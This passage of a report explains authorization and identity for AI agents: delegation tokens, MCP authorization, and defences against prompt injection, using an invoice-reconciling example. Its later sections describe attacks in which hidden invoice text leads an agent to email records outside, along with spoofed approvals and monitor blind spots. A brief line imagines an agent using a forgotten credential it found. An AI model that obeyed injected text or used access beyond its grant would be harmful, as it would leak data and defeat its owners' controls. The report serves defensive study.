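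Booth and colleagues raise another problem that per-request checks don't obviously solve. An agent may be allowed to read several sources that are harmless separately but sensitive in combination. The planning office's agent could combine inspectors' calendars, vehicle bookings and a list of overdue permits to work out which building sites will get a surprise inspection next week, even though each read passes its check. Booth and colleagues ask how an organization should judge the sensitivity of the combined answer, and whether the person who asked is authorized to see it.

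They also ask what counts as strong authentication for an agent, whether its identity should last only as long as one task, and how it could prove its authority for a particular action. They ask how to prevent prompt injection and how to limit the damage afterwards, which realistically assumes that prevention will sometimes fail. One proposed area of work is tracking where an agent's prompts and data came from, so that policies could take this into account. For instance, a policy engine might let the agent send an email after reading only internal files, but not after reading a complaint from a stranger.

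The proposed scope is narrower than the list of questions. The project would cover agents that an organization runs internally for office work, security or software development. At least at first, it would exclude agents from untrusted outside sources, although an agency with a public website will have to deal with those too. The standards under consideration include SPIFFE, the login and delegation standards OpenID Connect and OAuth, and SP 800-207. Like the earlier zero trust project, this one would produce a nonbinding practice guide with working examples built from commercial products.

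The ten-page paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, a conference session by Galluzzo (2026), who co-wrote the paper. That number doesn't indicate whether the respondents agreed on anything. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post that draws on the comments, focuses on familiar mistakes such as shared credentials and overly broad access.

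The project was still at the planning stage in November 2026. NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*, now uses "SI" (for "Super Intelligence") instead of "AI". It announces a summary of the comments and an online resource hub, where NIST will publish further material and accept feedback continuously instead of setting another deadline. This suits a fast-moving subject, but an agency that wants a settled standard before it deploys agents could wait a long time.

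NIST's work on agents also includes *control overlays*, which adapt SP 800-53, its general catalogue of security controls, to a particular kind of system. These overlays could have more practical effect than a practice guide because federal agencies already have to select controls from that catalogue.

Some people want OMB to act sooner. Nextgov's *Federal zero trust faces challenges with AI agents* (2026), an opinion article, calls for formally extending the federal zero trust mandate to autonomous non-human identities, supported by OMB guidance and NIST profiles written for agents. It argues that the government's identity framework treats non-person entities as service accounts and devices, a category never meant for software that sets its own sub-goals. The article says this extension and two other proposed steps are achievable within 90 days.

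OMB could perhaps write a memo in that time, but agencies would need much longer to comply, judging by their record with M-22-09. A first memo could reasonably require every agent to have its own account, a named owner and credentials that expire, since agencies can already buy or build what this requires. A binding rule on least privilege would be premature while NIST is still asking what least privilege means for an agent.

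## Whose identity and authority should an AI agent carry?

An AI agent can act under its user's identity, under its own identity, or under its own identity with authority delegated by the user. Suppose Ana, an accountant, uses an agent called the *reconciler* to check invoices. It looks up each invoice in her company's invoice service, compares it with the purchase order and marks the two as matched. Many invoices are scans, so the reconciler has a second agent, the *reader*, extract the amounts. Ana wants the agents to handle only invoices under 5,000 euros. She can also pay invoices, but the agents don't need that permission.

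### Four ways to give the agents access

The company can let the agents use Ana's login or a service account that several programs share. It can also give each agent its own identity, with either *standing rights*, which apply at all times, or a *delegation*, which grants the agent some of Ana's authority for this task.

| Arrangement | What the log shows when the reconciler matches an invoice | What a thief gets |
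|---|---|---|
| Ana's login | Ana matched it | Everything Ana can do, including paying invoices |
| Shared service account | `finance-tools` matched it | The combined access of every program on the account |
| Own identity, standing rights | The reconciler matched it, but not for whom | Every invoice the reconciler may ever handle, for any accountant |
| Own identity plus a delegation | The reconciler matched it for Ana | Ana's invoices under 5,000 euros, until the token expires |

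Delegation suits this job best because the log connects each change to both the agent and the person, and a stolen token is of little use. It also takes the most work, since a server has to issue tokens for each task. Standing rights make more sense if the reconciler runs every night for the whole department, because no particular person requested the work.

*AI Identity* cites a 2026 survey by the software company Gravitee in which only 21.9% of organizations gave agents their own identities, while 45.6% had them use shared API keys. An API key is a stored string that lets a program use another program's interface.

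In *Back to the Future: Why Agentic AI Needs a Strong Identity Foundation*, NIST describes how companies end up in the upper rows of the table. People share their passwords with agents, so the company can't show whether Ana or her agent approved a transaction. Developers give agents long-lived API keys because that is often the fastest way to get a prototype working, then leave the keys in configuration files and logs. Such a key usually gives access to everything the API offers, so a key issued for reading invoices may also allow an agent to pay them. Newer kinds of token can also grant overly broad rights. An agent that runs on Ana's laptop under her user account can open whatever she can, and the IT department may have no record that the agent exists.

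NIST is concerned that these familiar mistakes can do more damage with agents, because an agent works faster than a person and tries more routes to its goal. An agent with broad access might delete a whole dataset, or find a forgotten credential and use it.

### A token at each hop

Companies can build the delegation with OAuth, the standard that lets a user give one application limited access to another without sharing a password. An *authorization server*, usually part of the company's login system, issues the tokens. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Jones, Nadalin and colleagues) defines how a program trades one token for another.

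The program can send two tokens with its request. The *subject token* identifies the person whose authority will be used, and the *actor token* identifies who will use it. If the reconciler sends only Ana's token, the new token can name only Ana. Jones and colleagues call this *impersonation*, and the log looks the same as if the agent had used her password. If the reconciler sends both tokens, the server can issue one that names both Ana and the agent.

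The invoice job could then work like this:

1. The reconciler sends the authorization server Ana's token and its own credential, which could be an SVID. It asks to read and match invoices under 5,000 euros, and gets a token for the invoice service.
2. To hand over the scans, the reconciler exchanges that token for a narrower one addressed to the reader, and sends it along with the job.
3. The reader sends the narrower token and its own credential to the authorization server, and gets a token for the invoice service.
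4. The invoice service checks the reader's token and returns the scans.

| Field | Reconciler to invoice service | Reconciler to reader | Reader to invoice service |
|---|---|---|---|
| `sub`, whose authority | Ana | Ana | Ana |
| `act`, who is acting | Reconciler | Reconciler | Reader, after the reconciler |
| `aud`, who may accept it | Invoice service | Reader | Invoice service |
| `cnf`, whose key must sign | Reconciler's | Reconciler's | Reader's |
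| Permitted actions | Read, match | Read | Read |
| Amount | Under 5,000 euros | Under 5,000 euros | Under 5,000 euros |

Written out, the reader's token for the invoice service might contain:

```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.example.com",
  "sub": "ana@example.com",
  "act": {
    "sub": "reader",
    "act": { "sub": "reconciler" }
  },
  "aud": "https://invoices.example.com",
  "exp": 1796465400,
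  "cnf": { "jkt": "fingerprint-of-the-readers-key" },
  "authorization_details": [{
    "type": "invoice_access",
    "actions": ["read"],
    "amount_below_eur": 5000
  }]
}
```

The `iss` field names the server that issued the token, and `exp` gives its expiry time in seconds since the start of 1970. The `aud` field, or *audience*, names the intended recipient, so that the recipient can't use the token elsewhere.

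The `cnf` field supports *DPoP* (Demonstrating Proof of Possession). The reader creates a key pair, and the authorization server ties the token to the public key. The reader signs every request with the private key, and the invoice service verifies both the signature and the token. A thief who finds the token in a log can't use it without the private key. DPoP doesn't help if the thief controls the reader, because the reader can sign any request.

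The last field comes from *Rich Authorization Requests*, which lets a program ask for structured permissions. Ordinary OAuth permissions, called *scopes*, are short labels such as `invoices.read`, with no natural place for an amount. The company defines details such as `amount_below_eur` itself, so its programmers also have to make the invoice service enforce them.

### Authority that can only shrink

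*Attenuation* is the rule that delegated authority may shrink at each step but never grow. The reconciler holds the right to read and match invoices under 5,000 euros, so the authorization server should treat its requests on the reader's behalf as follows:

| Requested for the reader | Answer |
|---|---|
| Read invoices under 5,000 euros | Allow |
| Read invoices under 1,000 euros | Allow |
| Read all invoices | Refuse, because this adds the larger ones |
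| Pay invoices under 5,000 euros | Refuse, because this adds an action |

"Read and match invoices under 5,000 euros" may therefore become "read invoices under 5,000 euros", but not "read invoices" with no limit. The server also has to check each request against the reconciler's token, not Ana's own rights. Ana may pay invoices, so checking against her rights would let the payment request through.

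Token exchange allows attenuation but doesn't guarantee it, because Jones and colleagues leave the contents of the new token largely to the authorization server's policy. An agent can also carelessly request more access than it needs. If the reconciler asks for "read" and "write" in a single request that names both the invoice service and the purchasing system, it is asking for both permissions on both systems, even if it only has to write to one. Requesting a separate token for each system avoids this.

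Withdrawing a delegation is harder than granting it. An exchange creates no lasting link between the old token and the new one, so if Ana cancels the job, the reader's token may still work until it expires. The company can keep token lifetimes short or send revocation signals to each service.

### Why trust in an orchestrator stops at the orchestrator

The reconciler is a small example of an *orchestrator*, a program that divides a job among other agents and tools. Red Hat's *Zero Trust for autonomous agentic AI systems* (2026) describes a common weakness in these systems. The user logs in to the orchestrator, the orchestrator logs in to a tool separately, and everyone treats the whole chain as trusted. The orchestrator often logs in under its own name with a stored secret, so its calls carry no information about the user.

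Ana's trust in the reconciler gives her no reason to trust the reader. Another company might run the reader, and that company might keep copies of the scans or have weak security. The invoice service can verify that the reconciler is calling, but not that Ana asked for this invoice. The shop's payments service had the same problem with calls from the orders service.

A token from Ana's delegation gives the invoice service evidence of whose authority the caller is using. Red Hat also wants the reader or tool to prove what software it is running before it gets work, since a correctly addressed token can still go to a compromised recipient. Red Hat presents this as a design with sample code, so how well it works at scale is still unknown.

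### Passing the request on inside the company

To answer the reader, the invoice service may have to call a storage service and a tax service. It shouldn't forward the reader's token, which is valid only at the invoice service. *Txn-Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, 2023) describes *transaction tokens* for these internal calls. The first service exchanges the outside token for a short-lived signed one, which the other services pass along.

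API Evangelist's *Transaction Tokens* lists the main fields of a transaction token. For one scan, `txn` would hold a number identifying the transaction, `tctx` would hold request details such as the invoice number, and `rctx` would hold information about the requester. `req_wl` would identify the workload that requested the token, and `scope` would give the permitted purpose. The storage service can then release this one invoice without relying entirely on its caller.

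The tokens work only within one trust domain, so the company couldn't send one to its bank. They also fit single requests better than whole jobs, because the details have to stay constant as the call moves between services, and the reconciler may not yet have decided which invoice it will open next. The specification, *Transaction Tokens* (Tulshibagwale, Fletcher and Kasselman, 2026), is still a draft, with version 11 published in July.

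Each service also needs a decision from a policy decision point. *AuthZEN*, the OpenID Foundation's Authorization API, standardizes how an enforcement point requests one. The request names a subject (the reader), an action (read), a resource (invoice 4711) and any context (the job is for Ana), and the reply is essentially yes or no. AuthZEN doesn't standardize the policies themselves, so two products could return different decisions for the same request.

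### Authorization in the Model Context Protocol

Many agents connect to tools and data through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard. An *MCP client* is a program that makes the agent's requests, and an *MCP server* offers the tools. The current version of the standard is dated 28 July 2026, and *A More Predictable Release Cycle for MCP* (Delimarsky and Soria Parra, 2026) gives 30 March 2027 as the planned date for the next one.

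Suppose the invoice service has an MCP server on the company's network. Under Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the reconciler would get access in these steps:

1. The reconciler's client sends a request without a token. The server refuses it and returns directions for finding the right authorization server.
2. The client opens Ana's browser, where she logs in and approves the access.
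3. The client receives a token for this MCP server and includes it in every request. The server must verify that the token was meant for it.
4. If an action needs more rights, the server returns a list of them, and the client can ask for a new token. MCP calls this *step-up authorization*.

The Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) forbids the server from passing the client's token to another service. If the server has to call the bank, it needs a separate token from the bank's authorization server.

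These rules are sensible for one user and one agent, but they leave much unresolved. Authorization is optional in MCP. A server on Ana's laptop that communicates through standard input and output should instead take its credentials from its environment, which may well mean a stored API key. Tokens for remote servers are normally bearer tokens. Step-up authorization also broadens a token's rights, because the client should request the new rights together with the old ones. By the end of a long job, the reconciler could hold every right it needed along the way.

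*AI Identity* also criticizes MCP because an agent that has authenticated to a server implicitly gets access to all of its tools. The current version of MCP lets a server require different scopes for different operations, so developers can prevent this, but they can still put everything under a single scope.

MCP doesn't yet have a standard way to delegate part of the job to the reader. In *The New MCP Roadmap*, Soria Parra and Delimarsky (2026) acknowledge that authorization assumes a person approving access in a browser, while more and more callers are agents whose users aren't present. They list DPoP, identities for agents and narrower grants to sub-agents as future work. In *MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times*, Dhamsania (2026) warns that older servers may not follow the current rules, so a company should check which version a server follows before connecting an agent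 to it.

### Approval requests that people stop reading

Ana's approval is useful only if she reads the request. An agent that constantly asks for permission can get its user into the habit of clicking "allow" without reading, and the approvals are then weak evidence of what the user agreed to. NIST compares this risk to an attack on phone logins in which an intruder sends repeated prompts until the victim accepts one.

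MCP also allows *elicitation*, which means requesting more information from the user during a task. This is helpful if the reconciler can't tell which of two purchase orders an invoice belongs to. But Ana could type a password into the request, and the agent could then impersonate her. MCP's guidance warns developers not to use elicitation for sensitive information.

Ana could approve one plan to match the invoices under 5,000 euros and list the rest, instead of approving each of 300 invoices. NIST mentions that model providers are working on approved "flight plans" of this kind. The authorization server can put the plan's limits in the token, so the agent needs to ask Ana only about exceptions.

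If Ana has gone home by then, the CIBA (Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication) standard lets the authorization server send the approval request to her phone. Four exceptions in 300 invoices are manageable. If every action needed approval, *AI Identity* would be right that such approvals can't keep up with autonomous agents.

A company can also stop asking employees about routine connections. MCP has an extension for this, Enterprise-Managed Authorization, which InfoQ (2026) reports is now stable and in use at Anthropic, Microsoft and the identity company Okta. Employees sign in once, and administrators decide which MCP servers they can use. This removes most of the prompts but moves the decision away from the person who knows the task. An overly generous rule gives too much access to everyone it covers.

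### One name per type, instance or task

Designers disagree about what an agent's name should refer to. *AI Identity* distinguishes a trained model, a configured agent, a running workload and a delegated grant, which have different lifetimes. Suppose the company runs 40 copies of the reconciler, one for each accountant.

| One name for each | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Type, such as `reconciler` | One policy covers all 40 copies | An administrator can't cut off one copy by name |
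| Instance, such as `reconciler/17` | The log shows which copy acted | Somebody has to create and retire the names |
| Task, such as `reconciler/17/september` | The identity ends when the job does | 40 copies with 20 tasks a day need 800 names a day |

The company can combine all three by writing its policy for the type, recording the instance in the log and putting the task in the delegation token, which expires anyway. This gives most of the benefit of task names without creating 800 identities a day. But an instance name can't reliably distinguish between copies that share a key. Because software is easy to copy, the company has to make sure that each copy gets its own key and can't easily export it.

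### Extending the present standards or replacing them

*AI Identity* argues that identity systems for agents have to be designed from first principles. Unlike a person, who has one body and a continuous life, an agent can run as thousands of copies, keep no memory between tasks and respond differently to the same input. NIST instead recommends building on existing standards such as OAuth and SPIFFE. Tabata (2026) recommends the same in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, pointing out that offline access and long-running jobs were familiar problems in business software long before agents.

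The case for extending is stronger for Ana's invoices, because the agents, the authorization server and the invoice service all belong to one company, which can choose a single format and enforce it. *AI Identity* itself reports that the payments company Block already runs SPIFFE, WIMSE and OAuth together in production.

Delegation between companies is much less mature. Ana's agent might delegate work to an agent at another firm, which delegates to a third elsewhere. *AI Identity* finds no deployed protocol that can prove at the third or fourth hop which person authorized the action. The companies also have no common vocabulary for permissions, so a server may not be able to tell whether one firm's "view documents" is narrower than another's "read invoices". They also have no standard way to connect their logs.

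Several IETF drafts address parts of this problem:

- McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, proposes a consistent way to name the acting agent in different kinds of token. The first version was due to expire on 1 November.
- Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, propose six ways to record and check who has handled a delegation. Under the present standard, the invoice service may log the reconciler as an earlier actor but must ignore it when deciding on the reader's request.
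- AIMS, a broader design for agent identity, combines SPIFFE, WIMSE and OAuth. In April 2026 its section on security considerations still contained only a note that somebody had to write it.
- The Identity Assertion Authorization Grant carries a company's login decisions to outside applications. According to the Agentic AI Foundation, MCP's enterprise extension depends on it.

OAuth 2.1, which MCP uses, is also still a draft. A company that adopts any of these drafts now should expect to change its software later.

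*AI Identity* lists four gaps besides delegation. Companies can't confirm what an agent intends, can't reliably tell a genuine instance from a copy or a hijacked one, often can't see what their agents are doing, and don't know what constant cryptographic checks would cost for a large fleet. On visibility, the Gravitee survey found that organizations were 82% confident in their ability to govern agents but monitored or secured only 47.1% of them on average. Stricter identity rules could reduce visibility further if employees respond by using agents the company doesn't know about, so approved agents have to be easy to get.

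The best argument for building a new identity system is that existing ones can't verify intent, but a new one probably couldn't either. The reconciler can hold a correct, narrow and unexpired token from Ana while following instructions that a supplier has hidden in an invoice.

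## Can checking each request stop an AI agent that has been misled?

Checking each request can limit what a misled AI agent does, but it can't reliably stop the agent from misusing a permission that its job requires. Suppose Ana's reconciler is also allowed to look up supplier records and to email suppliers when an invoice doesn't match its purchase order. A dishonest supplier sends an invoice with a line instructing any program that reads it to send the supplier records to an outside address. The reader copies this line along with the amounts, and the reconciler follows the instruction.

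This is *prompt injection*, which means placing text in content that an AI agent reads so that the agent follows it as an instruction. It works because a language model receives Ana's request and the supplier's invoice as one stream of text, with nothing that reliably separates commands from data. Developers can train a model to ignore such text or add a warning to its prompt. But *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component* (Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar, 2026) cites work by Nasr and colleagues, who got past 12 recent defences, most of them more than 90% of the time.

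### Which calls get through

The misled reconciler might try several things. A check of its identity and the scope of Ana's delegation gives these answers:

| Call | Answer | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pay the supplier's invoice | Refused | Ana didn't delegate payment |
| Open an invoice for 20,000 euros | Refused | The limit is 5,000 euros |
| Read the supplier records | Allowed | The reconciler needs them to find contact details |
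| Email the records to the outside address | Allowed | The reconciler may send email |
| Mark an invoice as matched when the amounts differ | Allowed | The reconciler may match invoices |

Without the first two refusals, the supplier could have stolen money. But the records still leave the company, because the reconciler and its token are genuine.

Security engineers call a program in this position a *confused deputy*. It has legitimate authority, and someone who lacks that authority gets the program to use it for them. Here, the supplier can't read other suppliers' records but the reconciler can, so the supplier gets the reconciler to read them.

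In ordinary software, engineers can often fix a confused deputy by making it pass on the identity of whoever made the request, as Gmail does with its tickets. That doesn't work here because the supplier never makes a separate request. Ana's instructions and the supplier's text mix inside the model, and the resulting call carries Ana's authority.

### Harmless calls that do harm together

The reconciler has good reasons to look up a supplier and to send an email. The harm comes from doing both when the email goes to the wrong recipient, and a policy engine that evaluates each call by itself has no record of the lookup when the email request arrives. *ToolGuardian* (2026) describes a check that keeps this record and can refuse network access after an agent has read sensitive data, even if the policy allows each action separately.

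*Local Allow, Global Deny* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) measured how much a record of earlier calls can help. An agent was given a calendar task with a limit on total disclosure. The policy allowed each call individually, but the agent exceeded the limit in 22 of 60 runs. Comparing each call with the purpose of the task made little difference, with 20 violations in 60 runs. A guard that added up the disclosures prevented every violation and blocked none of 120 harmless runs.

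Some leaks are invisible even to a guard that remembers the whole task. Suppose a scheduling assistant may tell outsiders when Ana is free but not why she is busy. It offers 10 o'clock if her other appointment is an ordinary meeting and 11 o'clock if it is a confidential interview. Both times are free, so either offer looks fine, but the choice gives away the reason. The rule that the assistant breaks compares two runs:

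*If the request and the free times are the same in both runs, the offer must be the same.*

This rule requires runs to agree with each other, so a single run can't break it. Therefore, a monitor that sees one run at a time and never raises a false alarm can't flag any run, however capable the monitor is. Pandey and colleagues prove this formally, then test it on nine language models. When judging one call at a time, eight models approved every call in the leaking runs. The ninth blocked at least one call in 3 of 30 leaking trials and in 1 of 30 harmless ones. When the models saw both runs side by side, eight of the nine detected the leak every time.

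The proof shows what a monitor can detect, not how often agents leak information this way. Claude Sonnet 4.6 didn't in 80 trials. A company can prevent the leak by showing the assistant only the free times when it writes the offer, but then the assistant can't use the rest of the calendar in ways that might have helped.

### Actions nobody listed

An AI agent decides which calls to make as it works, so an administrator can't list them all in advance. A list of permitted tools is easier to write but too coarse. Oswal and Cadeddu point out that a company usually wants to control whom the agent emails or how much it pays, not whether it may use email at all.

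Their system refuses any action that nobody has defined and records the attempt. It keeps the names of the action's parameters but not their values, which might be confidential. An administrator can then define the action and write a rule for it. This is a reasonable way to build up a policy, but the agent's job must wait until somebody responds. The administrator also can't tell from a name such as `export_suppliers` whether the agent needed the action for its work or was misled by text in an invoice.

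A permitted call can give an agent authority that didn't exist when the administrator wrote the policy. Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, consider an agent that may spend $20 on a rented computer with read-only access. The price and the order are correct, but the machine comes with an administrator credential. They propose quarantining every new machine, account or credential until a second check establishes what it can do.

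### A thousand false alarms for ten real ones

A company could instead learn what the reconciler normally does and look for unusual behavior. That can work for an employee with steady habits, but an agent has no stable baseline. Its calls change with the invoices it reads, the wording of Ana's request and each new version of the model, and these ordinary changes can look like an attack.

Even a very good detector would have trouble, because bad calls are rare. Suppose a company's agents make 100,000 calls a day and 10 of them are bad. The detector catches 99% of bad calls and wrongly flags 1% of good ones.

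| | Calls a day | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Bad | 10 | 10 × 0.99 ≈ 10 |
| Good | 99,990 | 99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000 |

About one alarm in a hundred is real. If an analyst needs two minutes for each, the day's alarms take 34 hours to review. For half of the alarms to be real, the detector would have to flag 0.01% of good calls instead of 1%.

Blocking the flagged calls automatically would avoid the review but interrupt much legitimate work. If errors are independent, a harmless task of 50 calls has a 39% chance of at least one wrong refusal (1 − 0.99^50). A detector like this is more useful for choosing which logs to read first than for deciding whether to allow a call.

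### Rules on what a call contains

The most direct fix is to check a call's *arguments*, the details that the agent fills in, such as an email's recipient and text. A rule that the reconciler may email only addresses in the supplier directory would stop the email to the outside address. But the dishonest supplier could still have the records sent to its own registered address, so the company would also have to limit what the email may contain.

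How well these checks stop attacks depends heavily on their design. Aljumaily and colleagues counted how many of 33 attack variants on their test tools each kind of check would let through. The variants included addresses and file paths written in unusual forms. A list of permitted tools would let through 27, simple argument checks 18, more careful argument checks 6, and permissions tied to the task 1.

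They then tested the same defences on two small open models. The larger, Qwen2.5-7B, faced 156 attacks under each defence:

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| None | 86% |
| List of permitted tools | 67% |
| Simple argument checks | 21% |
| Careful argument checks | 22% |
| Permissions tied to the task | 8% |

The two kinds of argument check did about equally well because these attacks didn't vary the form of the arguments. Task permissions didn't make the model any harder to mislead. It still attempted the attacker's call 84% of the time, but the check stopped most of these attempts. The model completed at least 95% of harmless tasks with each defence.

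Every attack that got past the task permissions involved a false statement in a report the agent was supposed to write. The reconciler could cause the same problem by marking the wrong invoice as matched. No permission rule can prevent this, because the action is the one Ana asked for and only its content is wrong.

### Permissions written for one task

Ana's standing permissions have to cover every job she might give the reconciler, but one job needs far fewer. Tiffany, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Sapien*, present a system from Google that writes a new policy for each task. If a user types "Pay my Acme invoice", it works like this:

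1. A policy-writing model receives the request and the descriptions of the available tools. It doesn't see any invoices, emails or web pages.
2. It writes a policy that lists the permitted calls in order. Here, the agent must first read the list of invoices. It may then make a payment, but only to Acme and only for an amount on that list.
3. An enforcement program checks each call against the policy and keeps the results of earlier calls, such as the amounts, for later checks.
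4. If it refuses a call, it tells the agent why, so that the agent can correct a mistake and continue.

An injected instruction to pay somebody else fails at step 3, even if the attacker completely controls the agent. For Ana's job, the policy could allow an email only to the supplier named on the invoice the reconciler has just read.

Some conditions are hard to express in code, such as whether an email is really about a difference in price. For these, Sapien can ask another model a narrow yes-or-no question. An attacker may be able to fool that model too, but its answer can only add restrictions to the policy.

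The policy writer has less information when the request refers to instructions stored elsewhere. If Ana writes "Do the tasks on my to-do list", Sapien first allows the agent only to open the list, then writes further rules based on its contents. Anyone who can edit the list can therefore influence the policy, which follows from Ana's request to do whatever is on it.

### Tracking where data came from

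CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, keeps the invoice away from the model that plans the work. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain the method and extend it to several agents. For Ana's job, it would work as follows:

1. A planning model reads Ana's request and the tool descriptions, but no invoices. It writes a short program that fetches the invoices, extracts the amounts, compares them with the purchase orders, and either marks a match or emails the supplier.
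2. An interpreter runs the program. To get an amount from a scan, it calls a second, *quarantined* model, which can read the scan but can't use any tools.
3. The interpreter labels each value with its source and keeps the labels when the program combines values.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the labels against a policy. For example, it can refuse to send data from the supplier records to anyone who isn't allowed to read them.

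The hidden instruction reaches only the quarantined model, which has no email tool. It may cause that model to return a wrong amount, so that the program marks a match instead of emailing the supplier. But it can't add a step to the program.

This defence makes an agent less flexible, because the planning model has to write the program before the data has been read. If one scan contains two invoices, a program that expects a single amount may fail. According to Aljumaily and colleagues, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks in AgentDojo, a public set of tests for AI agents, compared with 84% for an agent without the defence.

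The protection can also fail when agents pass text to each other. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a system of three agents, each with its own CaMeL, and asked it to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague. A database entry contained a malicious instruction. The first two agents correctly treated it as data, but the coordinating agent pasted the summary into its instructions for the third. The third agent's planning model treated those instructions as trusted and added an email to an outsider. Ana's two agents could have the same problem if the reconciler pasted text from a scan into a new job for the reader.

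The repair, *multi-CaMeL*, sends instructions and data separately. The receiving agent's planning model receives a fixed instruction such as "send the provided content to the recipient", and its interpreter receives the content. The interpreter also blocks any tool's output from entering an instruction.

Data labels work best alongside a check on what a call does. *PACE* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combines the two, comparing each call's effects with authority derived from the user's request. In 1,167 paired cases, most of the protection came from the check on effects. The tested version can also restore a call that the data check blocked, so the paper's security proof, which covers a stricter version, doesn't fully apply to it.

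A company can also use the labels to decide when to ask a person. In a simulation by Aljumaily and colleagues, a reviewer had to approve consequential actions if the agent had read outside text. This reduced the harm that got past the task permissions by 62%, and the reviewer received just over one request for every two tasks. The reviewer was also simulated, with assumed rates of error and fatigue. Without the task permissions, a compromised agent could keep asking until the reviewer made a mistake.

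### Binding a call to a person

Other attacks rely on pretending to be somebody. For example, a message in a shared channel might claim to come from Ana's manager and ask the agent to delete a file. Kodathala (2026), in *aiAuthZ*, describes a gateway that ignores such claims and requires a cryptographic signature:

1. Ana's software signs each message she sends to the agent. The signature also covers the time and a number that works only once, so nobody can reuse an old message.
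2. The gateway verifies the signature and links the session to Ana.
3. Each tool call must include the identifier of her latest verified message.
4. The gateway checks whether Ana's role allows the tool, whether the arguments comply with the rules, and whether the agent has made too many calls. The policy sits on a separate machine that the agent can't access.

An approval should also apply only to the task it was given for. In an example from *ToolFence* (2026), an agent's memory contains an approval from an earlier task, and the system does not accept it for a new task.

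These signatures protect Ana from impostors, but not from the supplier's invoice. Ana did ask the reconciler to process it, so the email carries the identifier of her genuine message. Kodathala acknowledges this limit and relies on argument rules for such cases. He also concedes that a series of permitted calls can still cause harm together.

The gateway is useful only if the agent can't avoid it. In tests with two agent programs, Kodathala found that when their built-in file, web and command tools stayed on, the model used those and never went through the gateway. A company has to disable such tools, or keep the credentials at the gateway so that the other tools have nothing to log in with.

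### Watching agents on a research cluster

An agent that runs on a shared computing cluster can open files and start programs directly, so a check on its tool calls may miss much of what the agent does. *Attestation is All You Need* (Li, Niu and colleagues, 2026) proposes AEGIS, a system for high-performance computing, to address the "hijacked authorized agent", which has a researcher's full permissions but follows somebody else's instructions.

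Each agent gets a profile derived from its task, listing the folders, programs and network destinations it may use and how much data it may send. A monitor on every machine records what the agent does and sends a signed report to a central verifier once a second. The verifier compares the reports with the profile and checks for pairs of agents that pass data through a shared folder, since each might look harmless alone. Depending on the violation, the verifier can slow the job down, cut off its storage, suspend it or end it.

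Unlike SPIRE's attestation, AEGIS reports what a process has done, so it acts only after a violation has begun. In tests of four attacks, it typically took half a second to respond, and by then the agent had sent between 50 and 519 bytes. That is a tiny part of a research dataset, but 519 bytes could hold a password or a dozen bank account numbers.

### Results, and who wrote the attacks

The tests of these systems measure different things, so their percentages don't form a ranking:

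| System | Source of the attacks | Result | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sapien, short tasks | AgentDojo | Policy ruled out 93–95% of 949 attacks | 1 to 5 fewer tasks completed out of 97, and two model calls to write each policy |
| Sapien, long tasks | Its authors | Policy ruled out 65% of 212 attacks | Task success within 4% of an unrestricted agent's |
| Multi-CaMeL | AgentDojo, adapted for several agents | Average attack success fell from 12.9% to 0% | About 25 percentage points of task success on a separate benchmark |
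| PACE | Eight benchmarks | Lowest or joint lowest attack success in 76 of 79 comparisons | At most 3 points of task success |
| aiAuthZ | Its author, adapted from published incidents | Blocked every dangerous call from 15 models | At most 0.03 ms per decision |
| AEGIS | Its authors | Detected all 4 attacks in each of 3 trials | Less than 0.06% of processor time for the verifier |

Sapien's test is the strictest, because Tiffany and colleagues assumed that the attacker already controlled the agent and checked whether the policy left any way for the attack to succeed. For the long tasks, they chose attacks that misuse the tools each task needs, as the dishonest supplier does. A list of permitted tools ruled out 32% of these attacks. Sapien ruled out twice as many, but about a third were still possible.

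Multi-CaMeL's perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because giving each agent its own CaMeL had already reduced average attack success to 0.2%, and two of the five models accounted for nearly all the successful attacks when there was no defence. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without a defence, although Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that stronger attacks might succeed. The amount of task success lost to the defence depends heavily on the model. The two most capable models lost about 14 percentage points, much less than the average, so the loss may shrink as models improve.

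When designers write their own attacks, a perfect score mainly confirms that the system does what they intended. aiAuthZ's policy reserved the dangerous tools for the owner, and the test treated the caller as somebody else, so the gateway was bound to refuse. Kodathala's comparison with other defences is more informative. The fully tested models refused between 38% and 100% of the eight attacks on their own. A content classifier, which screens text for harmful material, flagged only four of the eight because the rest sounded like ordinary requests, just as a request to delete a file contains no harmful language even if the person asking has no right to the file.

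Kodathala also used AgentDojo's banking tasks, where aiAuthZ allowed payments only to known recipients. aiAuthZ blocked all seven calls that would have helped the attacker. But it blocked a legitimate first payment to a new recipient, and the share of harmless tasks completed fell from 100% to 80%. No attack had succeeded against either model without the gateway, so in this test the gateway did more harm than good.

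AEGIS raised no false alarms in 42 harmless actions, but that is too few to show that it could handle a busy system. If the actions were independent, a system with a false alarm rate of nearly 7% would still raise none in 42 actions one time in twenty. At 100,000 calls a day, that rate would mean almost 7,000 false alarms daily.

Independent attempts to defeat a defence would be more convincing, but they are rare. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) retested a defence that checks each call outside the model, using attacks that adapt to it. The adaptive attacks succeeded only 2.6% of the time, compared with 4.2% for ordinary attacks, though the sample size was only three. The result is encouraging because adaptive attacks had beaten defences inside the model more than 90% of the time.

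### Who writes the policy

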